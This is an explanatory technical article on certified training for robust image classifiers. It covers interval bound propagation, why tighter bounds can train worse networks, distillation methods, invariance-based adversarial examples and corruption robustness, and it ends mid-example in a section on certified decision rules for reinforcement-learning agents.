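The danger here is an adversarial example, an image that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. A classifier is robust at an image if it still gives the right answer after any change that moves each colour value by at most ε, the perturbation radius. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 allows every colour value in the image to shift by up to 8 levels at once.

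Researchers usually report three percentages for a set of test images:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly.
- Attacked accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when researchers search for harmful changes within the radius.
- Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that no harmful change exists.

A classifier's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, because a verifier can fail to prove that a robust prediction is robust, and an attack can miss a harmful change.

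### From the worst case to an upper bound

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the right class scores poorly against the others. Training for robustness aims to reduce the highest loss within the radius:

minimize over weights θ: average over images of [ max over x′ within ε of x: L(f(x′), y) ]

Here x is the original image, f(x′) gives the network's scores for an altered image x′, y is the correct class and L is the loss. Finding the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verifying the network, so researchers replace it with something easier to compute.

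Adversarial training uses the worst image that a quick search can find. The standard search, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves the image in small steps that raise the loss and brings it back whenever it leaves the radius. The search may miss the worst image, so it gives a lower bound on the true maximum. Certified training uses an upper bound instead:

loss at the worst image found ≤ true maximum ≤ loss computed from bounds

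The method gets the upper bound by computing the largest lead that each wrong class could have over the right one and putting these leads into the loss. If every lead is below zero, no change within the radius can make the network wrong. Training can lower the upper bound by making the network more robust, or by making it easier to bound without any gain in robustness.

### How interval bounds lose information

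Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a cheap and loose way to compute these bounds. It gives every neuron an interval with a centre c and a radius r, starting with the pixels, and works through the network layer by layer. For a linear layer with weights W and offsets b, the rules are

new centre = W c + b

new radius = |W| r

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. A ReLU is a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, so IBP applies it to both ends of the interval:

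new lower end = max(0, lower end)

new upper end = max(0, upper end)

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) gives the example of a network that computes 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, and the ReLU output lies between 0 and 2. The final output also lies between 0 and 2, and this interval is exact.

IBP does worse when a network subtracts related quantities. Suppose a network copies its input x into two hidden units and then subtracts one from the other. Let x lie within ε of 1, with ε below 1, so that a ReLU leaves both units unchanged. The output is x − x = 0 for every input, and its true radius is 0. But IBP gives each hidden unit a radius of ε, and the output weights are 1 and −1, so it computes an output radius of

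|1| ε + |−1| ε = 2ε

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates bounds as if one unit could be at its highest value while another is at its lowest, even when the two are always equal. Suppose the correct class leads by x − x + 0.1, where each x is the value of one unit and can vary by up to ε = 0.1 in either direction. The lead is always 0.1, so the classifier is robust, but IBP puts the lead between −0.1 and 0.3 and can't certify the image.

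*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) gives the general rule for a network of two linear layers. The true output radius is |W₂W₁| ε, while IBP computes |W₂| |W₁| ε. IBP removes the minus signs before multiplying, so positive and negative terms cannot cancel. With random initial weights and 500 hidden units, the IBP radius is about 18 times too large on average, and the error grows exponentially with depth.

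### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Linear relaxations are tighter bounds that track how each neuron depends on the input, so they give exactly 0 for x − x. Yet IBP often trains better networks, which researchers call the paradox of certified training.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same small network with five kinds of bound and certified each trained network with the bound used to train it. The networks classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, with a radius of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The tightness score in the table measures how well a bound certifies an ordinary network, and a higher score means a tighter bound.

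| Bound | Tightness | Continuous loss | Sensitivity | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Low | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Low | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | No | High | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | High | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | High | 70.2% |

hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so in any given network it certifies every image that IBP certifies. With perfect training, it would therefore do at least as well as IBP. Its worse results must come from the training process, which changes the weights in small steps by following the slope of the loss. Jovanović and colleagues identify two properties of a bound that can interfere with this process.

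The first problem is that CROWN's bounds can be discontinuous in the network's weights. Take a network that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight. For any w from −1 to 1, the lowest possible output is 1, which IBP computes exactly. CROWN replaces the ReLU with one of two straight lines below it, whichever fits better. Its lower bound is 1 when w is zero or just below, but drops to almost 0 when w is just above zero. The slope on either side doesn't reflect this jump, so a small training step can make the bound much worse.

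The second property, sensitivity, measures how complicated the bound becomes as the weights change. If training shifts the first layer's weights by a small amount δ, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in δ. CROWN's and DeepZ's bounds are ratios of polynomials in δ, whose degree can reach 60,000 for a network with two ReLU layers of 100 neurons each. A loss built from such bounds can have many local minima where training gets stuck.

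Five bounds are too few to separate these influences, and attempts to fix one property usually made another worse. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation more directly in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*. They averaged the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes jumps and makes dips shallower, and trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

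At a radius of 2/255 without smoothing, IBP certified 37.7% of images and a tighter bound, equivalent to CROWN, certified 36.7%. With smoothing, the tighter bound did better, certifying 39.0% compared with 34.1% for IBP. This is good evidence that a rough loss had limited the tighter bound's results. At 8/255, however, the tighter bound with smoothing certified 22.2%, while ordinary IBP certified 25.7%. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii require stronger regularization (pressure that keeps a network simple), which IBP provides.

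The paradox also doesn't always hold. On a five-layer network at 2/255, training with the tighter bound gave 53.2% certified accuracy even without smoothing, against 45.4% for IBP, and smoothing added less than two points. These figures come from running a strong separate verifier on every finished network, which may help networks that IBP cannot certify.

Looseness in itself seems to do only harm. Jovanović and colleagues widened IBP's intervals by a fixed amount at each end before every ReLU. On the MNIST task, certified accuracy fell from about 85% with almost no widening to 80% with a widening of 1, 45% with 3 and 13% with 5. They also used the widened intervals for certification, so part of the fall comes from the weaker check. Some variants ended at exactly 11.3% in every run, which is about the share of MNIST test images that show the digit 1. These networks probably gave the same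 answer to every image, which would make them perfectly robust but useless.

### How training tightens its own bound

IBP is very loose for an ordinary network but can be almost exact for a network trained with it. To measure this, Mao, Müller and colleagues define propagation tightness as

true output radius / radius computed by IBP

A value of 1 means that IBP is exact. The x − x network has a value of 0.

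In a network of two linear layers, an input can affect an output through several hidden units, and each route contributes the product of its two weights. IBP is exact only if, for every pair of input and output, all these products have the same sign. Products with opposite signs partly cancel in the true output, but their magnitudes add up in the IBP radius. Training on the bound therefore favours weights that give products of the same sign. Mao and colleagues prove, for linear networks and under some conditions on the weights, that the IBP loss pushes the network towards tighter bounds.

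This restricts what the network can compute. Suppose it must output both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ from the same hidden units, and none of its weights is zero. The sum requires every hidden unit to give x₁ and x₂ weights of the same sign, while the difference requires opposite signs. No network can meet both requirements, so either IBP is inexact or the network computes something else. In general, for a network of this kind with d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs that relate inputs to outputs can be chosen freely, or 19 of 100 when d = 10.

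Setting some weights to zero avoids the conflict, because different hidden units can then handle x₁ and x₂. This uses more units, which may be one reason wider networks do slightly better. Doubling the width of a seven-layer network raised IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 55.9% to 56.2%.

ReLU networks follow the same pattern. The researchers measured tightness for very small changes around each image, because the exact figure takes too much computation. On a four-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial training gave a tightness of 0.007 and a clean accuracy of 69.3%. IBP training gave a tightness of 0.977, so the intervals were only about 2% too wide, but clean accuracy was much lower, at 42.2%.

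A better bound can get a stopped robot moving again, but it does very little for a network trained with IBP, because the IBP bound is already nearly exact and the restrictions are in the weights. Engineers would have to retrain the network to remove them.

Some networks also perform well without high tightness. COLT, an older method that doesn't use IBP, had a tightness of only 0.009 on the same architecture at 2/255. It reached 78.4% clean and 60.7% certified accuracy, compared with 63.0% and 51.3% for IBP. At 8/255, COLT still had higher clean accuracy (51.7% against 42.2%), but it certified only 26.7% of images, compared with 31.0% for IBP. IBP's extra restrictions therefore seem to have hurt at the small radius and partly helped at the large one.

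### Relaxing the restrictions

SABR is one of two newer methods that keep IBP but reduce its influence. It searches for an adversarial image within the radius ε, then applies IBP only to a small box of radius λε around that image. The method is the same as IBP when λ is 1 and becomes adversarial training when λ is 0. A smaller box gives narrower intervals and so regularises the weights less.

MTL-IBP mixes the two kinds of loss:

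L = (1 − α) L(PGD) + α L(IBP)

A lower α gives more weight to the harmful images that the search finds and less to the interval bounds.

Neither loss is a sound bound on the true worst case. This doesn't weaken the final guarantee, because a separate verifier checks the finished network with sound methods. It splits a hard case into easier ones until it finds a proof, finds a harmful image or runs out of time.

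*CTBENCH* compares these methods on the same seven-layer network with the same verifier, and tunes them more carefully than earlier work did. EDAC, in the table, is a stronger form of adversarial training. All figures are percentages for CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Attacked, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.27 | – | – | 91.27 | – | – |
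| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 | 78.71 | 35.93 | about 0 |
| Adversarial (EDAC) | 89.18 | 72.42 | about 0 | 78.95 | 42.48 | about 0 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 36.11 | 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |

The zeros for adversarial training mean the verifier could not certify any of the first 10 images within 1,000 seconds each. They don't show that the networks are fragile. At 2/255, most images these networks classify correctly also survive the attacks.

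At a perturbation radius of 2/255, replacing IBP with MTL-IBP raises clean accuracy by 11.3 points and certified accuracy by 8.4, so IBP's extra restrictions reduced both. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues found that methods with lower propagation tightness always had higher certified accuracy at small radii. At 8/255, MTL-IBP gains 5.8 points of clean accuracy but certifies practically the same share of images, and the relation between tightness and certified accuracy is unclear.

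Reducing the pressure helps only up to a point. When Mao, Müller and colleagues lowered λ in SABR at 2/255, clean and certified accuracy both rose until λ reached about 0.4. Below that, certified accuracy began to fall because the verifier could no longer prove robustness for as many inputs.

Tuning affects all these comparisons. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that earlier studies usually chose one balance between clean and certified accuracy for each method. They instead searched for the best certified accuracy at each level of clean accuracy. IBP did better than its published results when training put more weight on clean images, so part of its poor record came from bad settings. Recent methods still had a clear lead at 2/255. At 8/255 all the methods were close, and IBP was among the best at high clean accuracy.

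Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune their methods on the same images they use for the final test, as CTBENCH does. Every method did worse when tuned on separate images, so the figures in the table are somewhat too high. The differences between methods are less affected than the figures themselves.

### Neurons that stay off

IBP training also makes many neurons inactive. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input is negative, so if its whole input interval is below zero, its output has a radius of zero and adds nothing to the bound. Having more inactive neurons also makes verification easier, because the verifier has to consider two cases for every neuron that might switch on or off within the perturbation radius. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, networks trained with IBP had about a third as many neurons that might switch as networks trained with EDAC.

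The evidence is mixed on whether inactive neurons are a sign of degenerate behaviour. The concern is that a network that uses fewer neurons may distinguish fewer things. At a radius of 0.1 on MNIST, MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP did, yet it had better clean and certified accuracy. So did TAPS, which uses IBP for the first part of the network and attacks for the rest. At 0.3, MTL-IBP and TAPS kept more neurons active than they had at 0.1, while IBP did not, and IBP also had lower clean accuracy.

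The number of inactive neurons is therefore a poor measure of damage, and a network's ability to keep neurons active when a task requires them may matter more. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training kept more neurons active at the larger radius, but none of the certified methods did. Neurons that switch off early in training are hard to reactivate, so the certified networks may be unable to recover capacity they need later.

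### Learning from a teacher

In 2026, researchers recovered some of the lost accuracy through distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher network's outputs. The teacher is an adversarially trained network, which is accurate but almost impossible to certify. The student learns to imitate the teacher while also reducing an IBP loss.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains the student to match the activations just before the teacher's last layer. This method, CC-Dist, builds on CC-IBP, which is closely related to MTL-IBP. At 2/255, it raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 54.13% to 55.18%, but the change in certified accuracy, from 34.89% to 35.05%, was well within the variation between runs.

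*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses the teacher's class probabilities instead. Its method, AD-CERT, trains the student to give an altered image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. In ordinary adversarial training, the loss keeps falling as the right class's lead grows, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target for that lead. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 80% and "dog" 10%, the best difference between the student's two scores is ln 8, or about 2.1. The researchers suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

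AD-CERT reached 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255. It certifies slightly more images than CC-Dist but classifies slightly fewer clean ones correctly. When Melis and colleagues ran both methods with the same teacher and settings at 2/255, CC-Dist certified only 59.80%. They had chosen the settings for AD-CERT, however, so this comparison probably understates CC-Dist's potential performance.

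Teachers are still much more accurate than their students at the larger radius. One of De Palma's teachers at 8/255 had 78.16% clean and 41.62% attacked accuracy, while its student had 55.13% and 36.80%. The verifier certified none of the first 500 test images for the teacher and 35.8% of them for the student.

Melis and colleagues also list SortNet, a network designed to limit how much its outputs can change when its inputs do. At 8/255 it has 54.84% clean accuracy and 40.39% certified accuracy, and the latter is about five points higher than that of any ReLU network. The low certified accuracy at this radius is therefore partly due to the networks and training methods, although SortNet is much less successful at 2/255.

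### What the lost accuracy bought

The clean accuracy lost between standard training and IBP has three parts. The drop from standard training to PGD comes from making the network resist known attacks. The drop from PGD to CC-Dist comes from making the network's robustness provable with the best current methods for clean accuracy. The remaining drop, from CC-Dist to IBP, brings no gain in certified accuracy, because CC-Dist's is 8.4 points higher than IBP's at 2/255 and about the same at 8/255.

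| What the lost accuracy bought | Points lost at 2/255 | Points lost at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to known attacks | 2.6 | 12.6 |
| Proofs | 7.1 | 23.5 |
| Nothing | 14.1 | 6.7 |
| Total | 23.8 | 42.8 |

About 59% of IBP's loss at 2/255 was therefore waste, and about 16% at 8/255. These percentages are approximate because the figures come from two studies, and better tuning of IBP would reduce the waste. The true waste at 8/255 may also be larger, since a future method might provide the same proofs with a smaller loss.

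The loss to known attacks at 8/255 comes from requiring robustness over such a large radius, or from the difficulty of learning that robustness. Loose bounds don't contribute to it, because adversarial training doesn't use an upper bound. If a task doesn't need protection against changes that large, a smaller radius would help more than a tighter bound.

Giving up the points in the second row produced proofs but no extra resistance to the attacks that researchers tried. At 8/255, CC-Dist's accuracy under attack is 36.4%, compared with 42.5% for EDAC, which is also far more accurate on clean images. The proofs matter if somebody finds a stronger attack, and attackers have broken many defences that once looked robust.

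If attackers alter a random half of all images at 8/255, CC-Dist is certain to classify at least 45% of all the images correctly, the average of its clean and certified accuracy. EDAC gets about 61% right against known attacks. A new attack would have to reduce EDAC's accuracy on attacked images from 42% to about 11% before its overall accuracy fell below CC-Dist's guarantee. At 2/255, a fall from 72% to 57% would be enough. The caution is therefore much easier to justify at the smaller radius, as long as engineers use one of the newer methods instead of plain IBP.

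## What certified classifiers do outside their guarantee

A certificate proves that a network's answer stays the same for every change within the perturbation radius, but not that it should stay the same, and it doesn't cover larger changes. Researchers have tested robust networks on both points, with results that seem to conflict. In one experiment, robust networks often kept their old answer after somebody turned one digit into another. In the other, certified networks often handled blurred, noisy or distorted images better than ordinary networks did.

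### Changes that a network should notice

An ordinary adversarial example makes a network change its answer when it shouldn't. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the opposite failure, the invariance-based adversarial example, in which someone changes what the image shows but the network's answer stays the same. Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that networks trained to be robust within a radius were more vulnerable to this failure than undefended networks.

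Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested the idea with people as judges. Let f(x) be the network's answer for an image x that it classifies correctly, and O(x) the label that people give it. An altered image x\* is an invariance-based adversarial example if

f(x\*) = f(x), O(x\*) ≠ O(x), and x\* is within ε of x

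People must also still see a valid digit in x\*. Without the limit ε, the attack would be trivial, because an attacker given an 8 could present any other digit that the network already mistakes for an 8.

If a certificate for x covers x\*, it guarantees the mistake.

The researchers used MNIST digits, with brightness from 0 for black to 1 for white. At a radius of 0.4, a black pixel can brighten to 0.4, a medium grey, and a white pixel can darken to 0.6. To alter an image, their program took training images of other digits and shifted, rotated, sheared and resized them to line up with it. The program then moved each pixel of the original towards the corresponding pixel of the other digit, as far as the radius allowed. The program was meant to make plausible changes, such as turning a 1 into a 7 or a 4. It altered 100 images at each radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by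 hand, in an editor that enforced the limit.

### What 40 people saw

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. All 40 agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image gave it the same new label.

| Alteration | Images with a new label |
|---|---|
| Automated, radius 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, radius 0.3 | 26% |
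| Automated, radius 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, radius 0.4 | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network trained with CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with tighter ones. Its developers had certified 87% of test images at a radius of 0.4. The network gave the original label to 96% of the automated examples, but its labels matched people's on only 63% of them (60% in the paper's introduction) and on 12% of the hand-made examples.

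These two figures depend mostly on the images. People saw a new digit in 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a network that never changed its answer would agree with them on about 63% of the first set and 12% of the second. The certified network was almost that stable. Its certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed stability on images where the right answer had changed.

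Robust training made a network worse at detecting such changes. On the automatically generated examples that people had relabelled, an undefended network matched the human labels on 33% at a radius of 0.3 and 51% at 0.4, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 matched them on 0% and 16%. The undefended network still missed about half of the changes or more. The sets of relabelled images are small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

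### Invariance spread further than protection

The researchers also adversarially trained networks at several radii and attacked them with the usual changes, which are meant to keep the label. The table shows the networks' accuracy under attack.

| Training radius | Accuracy under attack at 0.3 | Accuracy under attack at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

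Protection ended close to the training radius, but the networks remained excessively invariant to larger changes. A network trained at 0.2 had almost no protection against attacks at 0.3, yet it was worse than an undefended network at detecting real changes of 0.3 or more. Even training at radii below 0.1 made detection worse, and it worsened further as the radius grew.

Robust training thus had a drawback without the matching benefit for images outside the training radius. However, the comparison covers only adversarially trained networks, so it doesn't show how far the invariance of certified networks extends.

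### Features that are too robust

These networks do well on ordinary test images, so their developers can easily miss the fault. Tramèr and colleagues attribute it to overly robust features, which predict the label in a particular dataset and survive large changes to the image, but don't determine what people see in it.

Suppose every object belongs to class +1 or class −1 and has two features. The first, x₁, is +0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other, and people judge the class by its sign. The second, x₂, is +1 or −1. It is almost unrelated to the class in the world at large, but the people who collected the training data left out unusual objects, and in their data x₂ matches the class 99% of the time.

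Now suppose the designers demand robustness at a radius of 0.99. An attacker can reverse the sign of x₁ with a change of just over 0.5, so the network can't rely on it. Reversing the sign of x₂ takes a change of more than 1, which the radius rules out. A network that ignores x₁ and uses only x₂ is therefore right 99% of the time on the test data, even under attack. But moving x₁ from 0.5 to −0.49 changes the object's true class without changing the network's answer, so an attacker can make this network wrong about every object.

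One such feature in MNIST is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which helps to identify an 8 and hardly changes when every pixel shifts by up to 0.4. It does little to identify digits in general, since a thick pen produces many bright pixels in any digit.

The researchers suggest data augmentation, which adds copies of the training images, altered in ways that should not change their label. In the example, the designers could give x₂ a random sign in each copy. The network would then have to use x₁, and no network could be accurate at a radius of 0.99. The designers would see training fail and could conclude that the radius is too large.

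On MNIST, the researchers rotated and shifted the digits slightly during training. As they had expected, high accuracy under attack became harder to reach at larger radii. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) reproduced the main finding and tried a more direct remedy. On 100 hand-made examples from the earlier study, adversarial training reduced their network's agreement with people from 80.0% to 57.9%. They then trained a network on ordinary adversarial examples and 500 invariance-based ones together. This network agreed with people 71.0% of the time, but its accuracy under ordinary attack was 79.0%, compared with 88.9% for adversarial training alone.

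Adding the invariance-based examples only after adversarial training had finished reduced accuracy under attack to 52.1%. Using the automated method's labels instead of human labels reduced agreement on the hand-made examples to 28.0%, because many of the automated labels were wrong. This remedy therefore requires people to label altered images for every new task.

### An oversized specification

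The fault in the network certified at 0.4 comes from an oversized specification, not a loose bound. An exact verifier would have confirmed the same certificates, and might have added others covering images that people read as a new digit. Adversarial training, which uses no upper bound, produced the same kind of fault. Loose bounds might add to the invariance, since IBP restricts what a network can compute. However, Tramèr and colleagues did not compare certified and adversarially trained networks on the same measure.

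A smaller radius avoids certifying wrong answers, but it can also exclude harmless changes. Random noise may leave a digit readable, while a change of the same size concentrated in certain strokes turns it into another digit. A radius large enough to cover the noise also covers the new digit.

A better measure of distance would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. The researchers prove that finding such a measure is as hard as classifying the images, because anyone who had it could store one example of each class and give a new image the label of the nearest example.

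The problem also affects colour photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network with 73.71% accuracy under attacks of radius 8/255. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the network. By the researchers' criteria, 727 of them no longer fitted their original label.

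In 39% of those 727 images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. These images make up about 3% of the full test set of 10,000, and a network that fully met the specification would have to misclassify them. The rest of the 727 were too ambiguous to have a clear answer.

The specification at 8/255 is therefore somewhat too large. But 727 images are only about 7% of the test set, far too few to explain why certified training at this radius gives provable robustness for only about 35% of images. The true number of unsuitable images could be higher, because the attack was designed to fool the network and changed what people saw only incidentally. There were also few judges, and all the human ones were on the research team.

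Networks trained at a larger radius also do slightly worse on unaltered medical images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) found this consistently when comparing adversarial training at 4/255 and 8/255, and attributes it to the stronger limit on which features the networks can use.

### Blur, noise and brightness

Most images a classifier receives outside its training data were not designed to fool it. They may be blurred, noisy or badly lit, but the correct label stays the same. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial examples and errors on randomly corrupted images have the same underlying cause. If so, training against attacks should also help with ordinary corruptions.

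*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced standard tests for such corruptions, including CIFAR-10-C, which applies them to the CIFAR-10 photographs. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) is a version for handwritten digits with 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, rotation, fog and scribbled lines. Mu and Gilmer set the strength of each so that people would still see the same digit.

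Mao and colleagues used both tests on the networks from their benchmark of certified training, none of which had trained on these corruptions. Their measure of transfer was

accuracy on corrupted images / accuracy on clean images

On MNIST-C, they report that certified training generally improved this ratio over standard training, with a clear gain on images reduced to the digit's outline. Brightness was the main exception, and both certified and adversarial training failed on it. Adversarial training did better than certified training on images with an inverted vertical stripe. The effect of certified training was often large, but whether it helped or hurt depended on the corruption.

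On CIFAR-10-C, the certified networks again had better ratios overall. They did better than standard networks on blur, noise and pixelation, but worse on changes in brightness and contrast. The researchers suggest that robust training helps mainly with images close to the original, and that a change in lighting shifts the whole image far outside the radius.

Higher certified accuracy did not reliably bring better transfer, and the training radius made little difference for most corruptions. The gains are therefore more likely a side effect of how these networks are trained than a result of the guarantee. An engineer can't use certified accuracy to predict how a network will handle fog or blur.

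### A ratio that can flatter

Dividing a network's accuracy on corrupted images by its clean accuracy can make a poor network look good. On CIFAR-10, IBP training at 8/255 gives a clean accuracy of 48.5%, compared with 91.3% for standard training. Suppose that on blurred images the IBP network falls to 46% and the standard network to 64%. The ratios are then 0.95 and 0.70, so the IBP network appears far more robust, although its accuracy on the blurred images is 18 percentage points lower.

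Even with a perfect ratio of 1, the IBP network would recognise only 48.5% of corrupted images. The standard network does better if its ratio is above 0.53. A network that answers "cat" for every image also has a ratio of 1, so degenerate behaviour can get the top score.

This hardly affects the MNIST-C results, because all the networks have clean accuracies between about 98% and 100%. The CIFAR-10-C results are weaker evidence. Certified networks lose a smaller share of their accuracy, but they may not recognise more corrupted images.

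Mu and Gilmer also measure how much a network's error rises from clean to corrupted images, relative to the rise for a baseline network. This measure has the same weakness, because the "cat" network's error never rises. Plain accuracy on the corrupted images avoids the problem.

### Results that disagree

Two earlier studies measured plain accuracy on MNIST-C and found that robust training lowered it on average. In Mu and Gilmer's tests, an ordinary network averaged 91.2% over the 15 corruptions, while three adversarially trained networks averaged between 78.9% and 81.1%. On brightened digits, the ordinary network scored 97.3% and the others scored between 10.4% and 44.6%.

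*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) includes a certified network from 2018 and a network of the same design with standard training. The table gives their accuracy on some of the corruptions.

| Corruption | Standard training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 88% | 93% |
| Change of size | 80% | 87% |
| Outlines only | 63% | 68% |
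| Impulse noise | 91% | 65% |
| Zigzag lines | 80% | 61% |
| Inverted stripe | 41% | 20% |
| Brightness | 34% | 11% |
| Average of all 15 | 74.3% | 68.6% |

These results match Mao and colleagues' finding that outlines become easier and brightness harder, but the two sets of results differ on how common the gains are. The older network used a different certified training method, which may explain part of the difference.

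Network design may matter even more. Across the two earlier studies, the average for networks with standard training ranged from 74.3% to 91.2%. This 17-point spread is about three times the difference between the certified network and its standard counterpart. Certified training clearly changes which corruptions a network can handle, but the evidence for an overall gain is weak.

Adversarial training produced a similar pattern on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. In the 2020 study, it reduced one network's average accuracy on corrupted images from 39.2% to 29.1%. Accuracy in fog fell from 45.8% to 5.8%, while accuracy on pixelated images rose from 44.8% to 53.4%.

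Engineers who mainly want protection against corruptions can use a simpler method, which is to train with random noise. In the same study, adding strong random noise to the training digits raised average accuracy on MNIST-C from 86.9% to 92.4% and slightly raised clean accuracy. Training with noise doesn't prove that a network is robust, and it may not help with every new corruption. When Mu and Gilmer trained a network on all but one of 31 corruptions, its average accuracy on the one left out rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

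### When ignoring a change helps

The 15 corruptions in MNIST-C preserve an image's correct label, while invariance attacks change it. A network that ignores small differences between images may therefore do better on MNIST-C and worse against invariance attacks. Good results on MNIST-C do not show that a network can detect changes that alter the correct label.

But this doesn't explain why robust networks fail on changes in brightness, which also leave the label unchanged. Mu and Gilmer point to an earlier finding that the standard adversarially trained MNIST network treats pixels as roughly black or white, with a cut-off near 0.5. Almost all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.4 leaves black pixels below the cut-off and white pixels above it.

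Such a cut-off could produce all three results:

- Faint noise disappears, so the network is robust to it.
- A new grey stroke with a brightness of 0.4 also disappears, even if people read it as part of a different digit.
- If somebody brightens every pixel by 0.6, the background rises above the cut-off and the whole image turns white.

Real networks follow this rule only roughly. If the network trained at 0.3 had followed it exactly, it would have resisted attacks at 0.4, but its accuracy there was 7%. These studies don't show that certified networks use the same cut-off.

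A better specification would require stability only against changes that keep the label. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, propose a measure that depends on the direction of a change as well as its size. A direction is unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the right label. The threat of a change δ to an image x is

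largest value, over unsafe directions u, of [ max(δ · u, 0) / g(x, u) ]

Here δ · u is how far the change moves the image in direction u, and g(x, u) is how far the image can move in that direction before its label changes. If the label changes after a distance of 10, a change of length 8 along u has a threat of 0.8, and a change at right angles to u adds nothing for that direction. With exact distances, any change that alters the label has a threat of at least 1, because it has reached the boundary in its own direction.

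In one example, the researchers altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with a largest pixel change of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and extra colour saturation left the fruit recognisable, while the fourth change turned it into another class. A fixed radius treats all four alike, but the new measure gave the fourth a higher threat than the others. Nobody knows the exact unsafe directions for real photographs, so the researchers estimate them from training images of other classes. The estimate may be poor for images unlike any in the training data.

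Another approach is to train against more kinds of change. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) combines several ways of measuring the size of a change during certified training, and reports better robustness to geometric changes and altered patches. This widens the specification, which is useful caution only if the added changes leave the correct label unchanged, unlike a patch that covers the only object in a photograph.

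## Agents that choose the action with the best guaranteed outcome

Unlike a classifier's mistake, which ends with one wrong label, an agent's mistake also changes what happens next. Researchers have used bounds on a neural network's outputs to protect agents from false observations, such as a sensor reading that puts a pedestrian slightly to the left of their true position. They can use the bounds to choose a trained agent's actions at run time or to shape what the agent learns.

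Many agents use a network that estimates each action's value, which is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. An ordinary agent takes the action with the highest value for what it observes. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a more cautious rule called CARRL. The agent assumes that the true situation s may be anything within a radius ε of its observation. For each action a, it computes a number L(a) that satisfies

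L(a) ≤ min over s within ε of the observation: Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the network's value for the action. It then takes the action with the highest L(a).

The Bayesian guardrail could reject every action, but CARRL always picks one. A loose bound can therefore make CARRL overcautious only by changing how the actions rank.

### When looseness changes the choice

Suppose a robot can go ahead or stop, and its sensors leave some doubt about the situation.

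| Action | True range of values | Range from loose bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 2 to 9 | −5 to 10 |
| Stop | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

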